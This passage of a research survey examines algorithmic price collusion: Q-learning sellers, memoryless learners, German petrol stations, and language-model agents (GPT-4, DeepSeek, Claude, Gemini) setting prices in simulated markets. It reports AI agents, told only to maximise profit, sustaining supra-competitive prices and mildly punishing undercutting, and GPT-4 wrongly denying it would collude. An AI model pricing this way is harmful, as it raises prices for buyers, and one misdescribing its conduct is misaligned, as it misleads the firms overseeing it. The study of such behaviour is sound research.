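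Nobody has a comparable list of tacitly collusive markets, because tacit collusion is generally legal and hard to identify. Davies and Olczak therefore used laboratory experiments and the Commission's merger decisions. They studied 25 mergers in which the Commission had intervened. The Commission cited a risk of tacit collusion in 29 of the 222 markets involved, typically where two firms of similar size would hold most of the sales. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2011) reached the same conclusion about the Commission's approach.

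Merger decisions show where a regulator expects tacit collusion, which may not be where it occurs. If the Commission relied on the usual theory that small groups of equal firms collude most easily, its decisions would fit that theory even if the theory were wrong. Experiments give more direct evidence, but their participants have much less time to get to know one another than real competitors do.

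Selection could account for part of the gap, since firms that can collude silently have less need to form a cartel. Suppose there are 100 markets with two firms and 100 with six. Firms collude silently in 40 of the two-firm markets and none of the six-firm markets, and cartels form in a fifth of the remaining markets of each size. The authorities could then find 12 cartels with two members and 20 with six. These cartels would average 4.5 members, even though firms colluded, silently or through a cartel, in 52 of the two-firm markets and only 20 of the six-firm ones.

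*Explicit vs Tacit Collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2018) supports this explanation with a model in which firms can secretly cut prices. Firms that collude tacitly sometimes fall into price wars, which they could avoid by illegally sharing information. In the model, illegal cartels are least likely in markets with a few equal firms. Detected cartels may also be unrepresentative for other reasons. High cartel prices can also keep extra firms in business, which would make the cartels larger.

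Communication could account for the rest of the gap, because cartel members can agree on a division and reassure one another. Selection cannot explain the effect of the chat in Freitag and colleagues' experiment, since the researchers decided which groups could talk and nobody risked a fine. The single-market experiments in which talk raised prices among six and eight firms also suggest that communication matters. The records of prosecuted cartels are therefore weak evidence of how many firms can divide a market without communicating.

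## Self-learning pricing algorithms as the number of sellers grows

Pricing programs are easier to examine than human participants. Researchers can rule out communication, run the same market a thousand times, and look up how each program would respond to any price, whereas experiments with people show only what participants did in the circumstances they faced. Nearly all of these simulations concern high prices, not market division.

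### How a Q-learning seller works

A Q-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put such agents in a Bertrand market with differentiated products in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Earlier studies had found high prices among Q-learning sellers, but this was the first to clearly document the strategies behind them.

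With two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the Nash price in this market is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Each seller picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its only information about the past is the *state*, which is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible states, so each seller keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for every combination of state and price. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then always choosing the price with the highest Q-value.

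After each period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the price the seller chose, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the state that followed. The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the highest Q-value the seller has for any price a′ in that new state. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and the learning rate α, which is the weight on new experience, is 0.15. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and its best cell in the new state holds 6.00. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.00, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 6.00 = 5.15.

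To learn about prices other than the one that currently looks best, a seller picks a price at random in period t with probability ε = e^(−βt), where β sets how fast this exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.000004. At that rate, a seller prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. They stopped each session once no seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

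### One price cut and its punishment

Two sellers trained this way reached an average collusion index of 0.85, measured on profits. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

In a common case, both sellers settle on a price of 1.78, at which each earns about 0.32 per period. If one drops its price to 1.62, it earns about 0.36 in that period. The other seller then cuts its price to around 1.54, and the cheater prices just above that. Each earns about 0.25, so the first period of punishment alone costs the cheater about twice what it gained. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

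The punishment can last longer than the sellers' one-period memory because they have learned a response to each new pair of prices. They respond to two low prices with two slightly higher ones, and so on until prices return to the old level. The programs never learned a grim trigger strategy, which punishes a price cut permanently. Random pricing was so frequent during training that such a strategy would have trapped both sellers in a price war almost at once.

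The punishment made the price cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, but both sellers played a best response to each other in only about half of the sessions. In the rest, they missed small improvements. The average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent of profit.

### From two sellers to four

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The table shows these results alongside two other quantities that change as sellers are added, both calculated from the market's demand formula and the experiment's settings.

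| Sellers | Cells in each seller's table | Random visits per cell | Discount factor needed for the monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 50,625 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 759,375 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The usual theory does not explain the decline well. In all three markets, even with four sellers, the discount factor of 0.95 is far above the level needed to sustain the monopoly price.

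The size of the table is a more likely explanation for the drop. Every extra seller adds a price to the state and multiplies the number of cells by 15. Purely random visits to a cell also become rarer, because they require every seller to have priced at random in the previous period. Calvano and colleagues considered four random visits per cell barely enough for decent learning, and the markets with three and four sellers had far fewer. When they made exploration fade more slowly for three sellers and lowered the learning rate to match, the index rose to nearly 0.75. Poorer learning therefore accounted for roughly half of the drop from two sellers to three.

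An unstable number of sellers lowered the index more than the other market changes tested. When one seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the index fell below 0.60. Sellers played best responses to each other in fewer than 10 percent of those sessions.

Collusion among people usually declines faster as sellers are added, although Horstmann's price-setting participants came close to the programs' results. The human figures are based on prices and the programs' figures on profits, which makes the programs look more collusive. With linear demand and equal costs, prices 40 percent of the way from Nash to monopoly yield 64 percent of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. The programs also had hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, while most experiments with people lasted 60 rounds or fewer.

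### Learned punishment or accident

Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Programs can also charge high prices because they have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied algorithms that operate batteries and argued that seemingly collusive results can come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication.

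The clearest sign of such accidents is a high price among sellers that have no memory. These sellers cannot punish a rival, because they cannot condition today's price on yesterday's, yet Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that memoryless Q-learning agents settled on prices well above cost.

Banchio and Mantegazza explain how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). Suppose two memoryless sellers each choose between a high price and a low one. While both charge the low price, their estimates of its value fall towards the low profit they earn by competing. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates of its value hardly change. Eventually the low price looks worse, and both sellers switch at about the same time. Because they switched together, the high price pays well for a while. Then one of them tries the low price, finds it profitable, and the cycle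 starts again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling* and argue that it can sustain market division as well as price fixing, with little need for sellers to monitor each other.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies sellers that do not know they have a rival. Each tracks only the average profit it has earned from each price. Which price looks more profitable depends on how often the two sellers happen to choose the same price in the same period. Suppose each seller earns 0.8 when both choose the high price and 0.4 when both choose the low price. When their choices differ, the low-price seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If their choices match 75 percent of the time, the high price earns 0.60 on average and the low price 0.55. Both sellers will then prefer the high price, although either would earn more in any given period by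 undercutting. If their choices match 70 percent of the time, the low price earns more on average.

Identical programs that use no randomness match each other every time, and Douglas and colleagues prove that they always end up at the high price. Programs that never stop exploring at random do not end up there in the long run. If the randomness fades over time, the outcome depends on early chance events. Similarly, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports hardly any collusion among memoryless Q-learning agents that seldom update their prices at the same moment.

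The main reply is that poor exploration results from the researcher's choice of method. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reran the memoryless case with two sellers of the same product, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Asker and his colleagues had started their programs with unrealistically high Q-values, so each price a program tried did worse than its Q-value implied, and the program moved on to another. Prices again stayed high with that method, but they almost always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when the programs used random exploration that gradually faded.

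Results were similar for sellers with a one-period memory. Under random exploration, impatient sellers priced competitively, and only patient ones earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. When Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts in these markets, the patient sellers punished the cuts. High prices that appear only when sellers have memory and value future profits are hard to explain as accidental.

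This answers the claim that all such collusion is accidental, but only for sellers trained in a particular way. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that this training is unrealistic. The sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperforms that algorithm. They think firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange this. They also find that collusive strategies take too long to learn to be useful to a firm, since a million price changes at one per hour would take 114 years.

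Firms could shorten the wait by first training their programs in a simulation, though the programs would still have to learn in the real market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The index then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

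*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the simulations use Q-learning, despite a lack of evidence that sellers widely use it to set prices.

### Why the cause matters when adding sellers

If sellers have learned to punish undercutting, adding sellers raises the gain from undercutting relative to the later loss, as in the standard theory, and makes the punishments harder to learn. The first effect is a lasting obstacle to collusion, but longer training or a better learning method can overcome the second, as the higher index for three sellers with more exploration suggests.

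For a memoryless seller, the table stays at one cell per price however many rivals it faces, so the effect of adding sellers depends on how closely their choices are correlated. If each rival independently matches a high price 90 percent of the time, three rivals all match it only 73 percent of the time. Accidental collusion should then decline quickly as the number of sellers grows. But identical, deterministic sellers facing the same costs and demand make the same choices, so ten would keep prices high as reliably as two. In that case, adding sellers would not reduce collusion, but changing one seller's program or the timing of its decisions might.

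The cause of collusion also determines which other remedies work. Douglas and colleagues point out that hiding rivals' prices from the programs would prevent learned punishments but not accidental collusion.

### Faster learners and human rivals

A newer method has reduced the learning time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic algorithms, which replace the table with neural networks. Trying one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the seller does not have to try every combination. In the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, the algorithms settled within about 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly price changes.

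The average index was about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three. It was lower still with four, where useful punishments took about 100,000 periods to emerge. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because sellers choosing prices at random would score about 0.40. Forced price cuts provide stronger evidence. They were unprofitable in 36 percent of tests with two sellers and 30 percent with three, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the profitable cuts gained only a few hundredths of a percent. Sellers therefore do learn to punish price cuts with this method, but less reliably than with slow Q-learning, and adding a third seller makes no clear difference.

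Experiments with both algorithms and human sellers suggest that the share of sellers using an algorithm matters as well as the number of sellers. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner compared trained Q-learning agents with people in the same markets. In markets with two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of algorithms. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition only when most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

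Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg replaced one human seller with a fixed program that followed a version of tit-for-tat, matching how cooperative its rivals had been. Prices rose significantly in markets with three sellers, but not in markets with four. The firm with the program earned less than its human rivals, so it would have had little reason to keep using the program. The result shows that one predictable seller can help a small group sustain higher prices. Because the program did not learn, the experiment does not show whether a program would discover such behaviour by itself.

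### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied how margins changed when stations adopted it. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had, as Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Frick puts the increase at almost a third when nearby competitors adopted it.

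The comparison with stations that adopted alone is the most informative, because a lone adopter should also have gained if the software had simply helped a station understand its customers better. Margins also rose gradually over a couple of years, which fits a process of learning. However, Assad and colleagues could not observe which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, so they may have misclassified some.

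The study's results also don't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had merely started moving their prices together, since both explanations require two programs. The programs are unlikely to have learned from scratch by Q-learning, because stations changed prices about once an hour, and at that rate two years is far too short.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that sellers may need similar software to coordinate, and they found that Q-learning agents facing language models stayed near competitive prices. The petrol station evidence is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it, because two things changed when the second station adopted the software. The number of programs rose and the sellers became more alike, while the number of sellers stayed at two.

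## Language-model sellers: how number and choice of model affect prices

In experiments with language-model agents, researchers choose how many sellers there are and which model runs each one. They can therefore separate the effect of the number of sellers from that of their similarity, which isn't possible with the petrol station data. The agents also need no training in the market, so a run takes a few hundred rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

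### The usual experiment

Most of these experiments follow a design that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer introduced in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In that design, OpenAI's GPT-4 sets each seller's price in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning agents.

Every round, each agent receives its unit cost, a price above which it would sell almost nothing, and a table of the last 100 rounds. The table gives both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The agent does not know the demand formula or that its rival is a program. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so the agent writes down its plans and what it has learned, and receives these notes in the next round. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

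The agent's main instruction is to maximise the user's long-run profit. Fish and colleagues tested two versions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. One also told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Prices ended above the Nash benchmark with both versions. They were higher with the first, sometimes above the joint-monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. The hint about lower prices does not explain the gap by itself, because when the researchers asked agents with the first version, they also knew that a lower price sells more. Prices also stayed above the Nash benchmark with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model.

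A firm could not have discovered this by asking GPT-4, which answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

### Whether the agents' notes matter

The notes often give reasons for a price, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Fish and colleagues tested this by returning to an early round of a finished run, replacing one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asking the agent for a price again. The new price was higher by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup over cost, while sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

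There is less evidence that the agents punished price cuts. With the first version of the instruction, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the first seller had kept its price down, the other would have cut its own by only about 2 cents in total. With the second version, the response was even smaller. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a typical Q-learning seller responded to a 16-cent cut by cutting its own price by 24 cents. The language-model agents kept prices high with much milder retaliation, so the prospect of a price war may have mattered more than actual price wars.

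### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues used the same demand formula and costs, and ran markets with two to five copies of a small open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each agent's instructions gave it a discount factor of 0.95. They did ten runs for each number of sellers. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

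They compared prices in every market with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. But the Nash price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates collusion in larger groups. The last four columns of the table use benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above 1.47 | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Above own Nash price | Collusion index |
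|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | never | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Five sellers' prices were almost competitive by the original measure, but 15 percent above the competitive price when compared with the right benchmark. Even that figure is probably too low, because the price used for this group is the lowest that any seller charged in the last round. Four sellers raised the price by about the same percentage as two, but they captured less of the possible increase.

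Three sellers colluded more than two, which standard theory does not predict. This may be partly because the joint-monopoly price for three sellers happens to be 2.00, a round number that copies of a model can easily settle on. One agent said it was staying at $2.00 because this matched its competitors' prices. If the sellers chose 2.00 because it was round, they would score 1 without having looked for the most profitable price.

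The stability condition does not explain the drop after three either. As with the Q-learning sellers, a discount factor of 0.95 is far higher than four sellers need to meet it. Keppo and colleagues think that the agents became less sure of what their rivals would do. In their written reasons, agents sounded confident when there were three sellers but often worried about undercutting when there were five. Agents in larger groups also had more to read. A full table of 100 rounds contains 400 numbers with two sellers and 700 with five, and a small model may have had trouble using them all. If so, a stronger model might sustain collusion in a larger group, just as slower, more thorough learning raised the index for three Q-learning sellers.

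How long prices took to settle is a poor measure of how hard it was for sellers to collude. Prices counted as settled only when they were all within 5 percent of one another, which is harder to achieve with more sellers. If each price varies independently by the same amount, the gap between the highest and lowest of five prices is about twice the gap between two. Prices also didn't have to be high to count as settled. Two sellers that gave no weight to future rounds settled at the competitive price after 159 rounds.

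### Unequal pairs

Keppo and colleagues also varied how similar two sellers were. They repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then added an instruction not to collude. The table shows how far prices were above or below the two-seller Nash price, the right benchmark for all of these markets.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told not to collude |
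|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% | −29% |
| Both impatient | 0% | −29% | −30% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% | −28% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% | −2% |

(There were ten runs of each pair with the DeepSeek model and five with GPT-5-mini.)

The impatient sellers had a discount factor of 0. With the DeepSeek model, replacing one of two patient sellers with an impatient one cut the price increase from 22 percent to 10 percent. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience itself disrupts collusion. However, 10 percent is about halfway between the results for two patient sellers and two impatient ones, as expected if each impatient seller lowered the price by a similar amount. With GPT-5-mini, the unequal pair's result was closer to that of the patient pair than to that of the impatient pair. A better test would compare an unequal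 pair with two sellers that share the same intermediate patience.

The test of unequal data has a similar gap. In one run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60, and the rival settled at 1.55 to take some of that seller's customers. But the test included no market where both sellers lacked this information, so prices could have been lower because the sellers had less information in total, rather than because one had more than the other.

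A difference in ability between the models barely affected final prices. When the 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices ended 21 percent above the Nash price, almost the same as with two copies of the larger model, but they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices, until the smaller model settled near 1.80 and the larger one just below that.

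Pairing the language model with a trained Q-learning agent almost ended collusion. Prices never settled, and they were 2 percent above the Nash price when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8 percent above it when the agent kept learning. Keppo and colleagues argue that the Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the result, because the Q-learning agent had learned its strategy against a different partner. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers lost most of their collusion when they met new partners, even though those partners ran the same algorithm.

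For the GPT-5-mini sellers, an increase of 57 percent means a price of 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. At that price they lose so many customers that each earns only about 14 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion. They harmed buyers more than the DeepSeek pair did but gained much less themselves.

The instruction not to collude pushed the patient pair's prices below the Nash price, almost to cost. Each seller earned about a tenth of what it would have earned at the Nash price, so a firm that noticed this would have good reason to remove the instruction.

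### Four copies of one model

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and changed the models. Each seller ran the cheapest model from one of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, or DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible and otherwise set it to the minimum. The demand formula and costs were again the same. The agents used a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' first instruction, a table of the last 20 rounds, and notes of at most 80 words.

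Lee tested eleven combinations of models: four with copies of one model, six with two copies each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the outcome over the last 50. The collusion index here is the share of the extra profit from full collusion that the sellers captured.

Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent. Their prices settled between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds, and 17 of the 20 runs came close to the monopoly profit. This is a high level of collusion for four sellers. Measured on prices, they scored 0.80, compared with 0.43 for human sellers in Horstmann's four-firm price markets.

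Four Gemini sellers captured 72 percent on average, with profits near the monopoly level in 16 runs. In the other four runs, all the sellers kept their first-round price of 3.00. That is so far above the joint-monopoly price of 2.05 that each earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 alone would have earned about 14 times as much in that round, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

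The DeepSeek sellers captured 24 percent, but few runs were close to that average. In half of the runs, the sellers undercut one another a cent at a time until prices were close to the Nash benchmark. In the other half, prices settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

On average, the GPT sellers earned no more than they would have under competition, although they did not compete. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and they lost too many customers. Profits were near the monopoly level in four runs, and the price fell below cost in the other two. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the others' prices, so they all followed whichever seller had moved last. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly, which the profit index alone does not show.

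These results suggest that copies of one model can avoid much of the problem of settling on a price by opening at the same one. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Their prices then fell until they stabilized. DeepSeek and GPT sellers opened at widely varying prices and colluded less.

Once the Gemini and Claude sellers stopped looking for better prices, they rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. During the first 30 rounds, they lowered their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After that, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. Undercutting could also be quite profitable, since a seller could raise its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50 while the other three charged the joint-monopoly price. Prices probably stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped looking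 for better ones, so the stability condition is little help in predicting how many sellers could keep prices high. Ten copies of Gemini would presumably also all open at 3.00, but nobody has tested whether they would then settle on a high price.

### Mixed markets

Lee found that mixing models did not generally reduce collusion, although it should if sellers need to predict one another. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results depended on which models were in the market.

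| Sellers | Collusion index | Average index of the same models unmixed | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
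| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Results for Claude sellers depended heavily on which model the other sellers used. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with Gemini raised the index from 0.79 to 0.92, while replacing them with DeepSeek lowered it to 0.33. Gemini sellers opened with the highest prices, and their prices stopped falling at a higher level than the other models' did. Claude lowered its prices along with its rivals early on and then stopped, so a market of Claude and DeepSeek sellers settled at a lower price.

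GPT sellers mainly affected whether prices settled. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of the 120 without them. The GPT sellers kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding.

The market with one of each model had the lowest average price, and half of its runs ended near the Nash benchmark. This is the best evidence that mixing models can help buyers. It is the only one of the seven results from mixed markets that remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing all seven, and only on one of two tests. The other results are suggestive, and the effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

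Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. In Lee's markets, following that advice would have lowered prices for some combinations and raised them for others.

### Why the highest opener earned least

When two models shared a market, they rarely shared the profits equally. DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers earned more than Gemini sellers, and all three earned more than GPT sellers. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but gained the least of the three models that colluded.

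In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers earned more by charging slightly less. They charged 1.79 on average, while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85. In this market, a price 6 cents lower brings about 27 percent more sales but only about 18 percent more profit, because the margin on each unit is smaller. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87 percent of the gain from full collusion and the Gemini sellers 59 percent.

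The Gemini sellers could have closed the gap by matching the lower price, but by then they seldom reacted to being undercut, so the DeepSeek sellers kept their advantage for the rest of the run. Lee compares this to price leadership among ordinary firms, where one firm keeps its price high and its rivals sell more by charging slightly less.

Claude's advantage over Gemini was smaller. They charged the same price or earned the same profit in 14 of the 20 runs, and Claude was ahead in the other six. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, so the order varied slightly between markets.

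A firm choosing a pricing model for its own benefit would therefore not necessarily choose the one that raises prices most. If another firm uses that kind of model, it would do better with one that follows closely behind. An authority that looks for the firm with the largest profits could also miss the firm whose agent raised the price.

### Why the two studies differ on four sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that four sellers' prices ended only 11 percent above the competitive price, while Lee's four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the gain from collusion. Much of this gap arises because the two figures use different measures. On Lee's scale, the average price in Keppo and colleagues' four-seller markets gives an index of about 0.57, which is between Lee's results for Gemini and DeepSeek.

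The choice of model could easily explain the rest of the difference, since Lee changed only the model and got average results from −0.15 to 0.79. The market does not explain it, because both studies use the same demand and costs. Both studies include a DeepSeek model, but not the same one, and Keppo and colleagues' model generated long reasoning before its answer.

The instructions and information also differed. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a discount factor and a table of up to 100 rounds. Lee's agents had no discount factor and saw only 20 rounds. Lee based their instruction on the wording that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

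The length of the experiment also matters. Keppo and colleagues' four-seller markets took 542 rounds on average to settle, so most would still have been changing at round 200, when Lee's experiment ended. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices had stayed similar for long enough. Lee avoided such a rule because a pilot showed that it would stop runs before later price changes, more often for some models than for others.

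Lee's experiment shows that four sellers can collude, but it cannot show whether two or three copies of the same models would have colluded more. Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, but with only one model. Neither study used any provider's strongest model. Fish and colleagues' check with GPT-5.2 used a more capable model, but with only two sellers.

### What each agent sees

The same model can behave very differently depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. They started from a two-seller version of Fish and colleagues' design, in which prices were close to the joint-monopoly level, and changed one part at a time.

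Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the round-by-round table with a summary of the average sales and profit at each price the agent had tried. Making both changes lowered the index further, and it fell to 0.13 when the agents also chose probabilities for different prices and updated them only every 50 rounds. Choosing probabilities instead of a single price made little difference without the other changes. Bichler and colleagues ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

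A shorter table did not lower prices as long as it still listed each round. Lee's use of 20 rounds instead of 100 is therefore unlikely to explain why the results differ from those of Keppo and colleagues.

The agents' notes suggest why the format mattered. Agents that saw their rivals' prices round by round wrote about those rivals in at least 96 percent of their notes, and had the information to follow a rival's price increase or plan around its response. Agents that saw a summary without rival prices wrote about rivals in 6 percent of their notes or fewer. They wrote mostly about which prices had worked for them, and were mainly searching for a profitable price.

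The difference was clearer when the sellers offered an identical product and the cheapest took every customer. Pairs of agents with the full table kept 85 percent of the gains from trade, while pairs that used summaries, could not see each other's prices and updated every 25 or 50 rounds kept 5 percent.

Hiding prices did not always protect buyers. In another run, one agent had the full table while the other had only a summary without its rival's prices. The second agent learned from its own sales that it could still charge high prices, because the first kept returning to them. Prices rose and fell in cycles but stayed well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information earned 71 percent of the profit. As in Lee's markets, the seller that kept the price up gained less than the seller that followed.

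Firms may also have reason to choose a set-up that leads to lower prices. Agents that used summaries and updated every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still learning. These agents would push prices down if every firm used them, but a firm choosing alone might care only about beating its current rivals.

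Bichler and colleagues also ran a few larger markets with the identical product, where cost was 0.10 and the monopoly price 0.36. With three agents that all had the full table, the price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. With four, it reached 0.36 in round 74 and stayed there. In two three-seller markets that mixed these agents with summary-based ones, and where every agent could see its rivals' prices, prices ended close to the competitive level. The four-agent run shows that language-model agents can hold the monopoly price in a market where, according to standard theory, each added seller makes collusion much harder to sustain. Because these are single runs, they do not show that a fourth seller raises prices.

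## Language-model agents that divide products between them

Lin and colleagues placed two language-model agents in the two-product market from the opening example, in which each seller makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The agents quickly specialised, but their prices suggest that in most runs they were not colluding.

### What the two agents did

Each run lasted 50 rounds. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. In the first version of the experiment, from 2024, each agent received the results of up to 30 past rounds but not the number of its rivals. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A 2025 revision tested more models, shortened the history to 15 rounds and added the concentration index described earlier.

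Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a firm's quantities divided by their average. For two products, this equals the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one. At the Nash benchmark it is already 0.27, because each firm makes 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other.

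In all ten runs with reversed costs, the firms specialised significantly more than this. In eight of the ten, each firm settled on about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, which gave it about 94 percent of that product's sales.

When both firms had the same cost for both products, they split production roughly evenly. In some of these runs, total output was close to the joint-monopoly level, so the firms kept prices up without dividing the products between them. They clearly divided the products only when cost differences suggested which firm should make which product.

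Lin and colleagues also ran ten markets in which the firms set prices and could invest in cheaper production. Only two ended with each firm specializing in a different product. In seven, one firm earned so much more than the other that it took over both products, and in one, both firms sold both products at the same high price. The instructions partly prompted the two divisions, because they told the agents that they did not need to sell both products and advised them to focus on the other product if they couldn't match a competitor's price on one.

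### Specialisation without high prices

Lin and colleagues treat specialisation beyond the Nash benchmark as evidence of market division, though they note that the firms often produced more than a monopolist would. To show how much this overproduction matters, the table applies the demand formula to the typical quantities and compares the results with other possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Units from the cheaper firm | Units from the other firm | Cheaper firm's share | Specialisation | Price | Profit per firm |
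|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 46.7 | 26.7 | 64% | 0.27 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Full division | 60 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Typical run | 80 | 5 | 94% | 0.88 | 57.50 | 1,438 |
| Each firm makes all it can of its cheaper product | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
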